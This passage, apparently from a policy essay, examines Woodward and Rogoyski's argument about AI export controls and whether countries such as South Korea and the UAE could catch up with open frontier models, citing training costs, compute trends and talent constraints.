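Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse powers once they have used them, and that even a leaky export control can do harm for months. This is their reply to critics who might call the directive a one-off or say that export controls on software always leak. A better objection is that the supply of new open models is itself uncertain, because Washington has considered restricting Chinese models and Beijing has considered restricting downloads. Stored copies would survive either restriction, but they would fall further behind each month.

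### Whether a trailing state could catch up

Cost is a serious barrier to reaching the closed frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion in 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts, compared with about 5 megawatts for Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. The European Union plans four or five centres of about 100,000 chips each, while one xAI site, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000.

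Matching an older model takes much less compute. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed for a level of capability about every eight months. Matching a model L months later therefore takes about 2^(−L/8) of the original compute, or 35 percent after a year. If Kimi K3 took 1.0 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as estimated earlier, matching it a year later would take 3.5 to 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each team in the Korean competition may have enough chips to do that in six months.

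This result depends on more than chips. The Korean government supplies its teams with chips on equal terms, yet their scores differed widely in August. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese AI founders estimate that a shortage of computing power leaves their country about two years behind the United States. The best Chinese models, however, are only months behind. Skill, data and access to other developers' methods probably explain much of the difference.

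Skilled researchers are harder to hire quickly. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that money alone cannot buy the experience of the leading laboratories. Saudi Arabia partly avoided the problem by commissioning a model from MiniMax, a Chinese company, but it now depends on MiniMax for the next one.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country outside the United States and China is credibly on course to reach the frontier independently. That seems right for the closed frontier, and even the strongest national programmes rely on American chips. The open frontier is a more realistic target, and the UAE's K2 Horizon and South Korea's Motif 3 have already come close to it. The UAE has the money to continue, and South Korea plans a much larger programme for 2027. If either country overtakes the Chinese open models, its next release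 could give attackers capabilities they cannot already download, even if it is still months behind the closed frontier.
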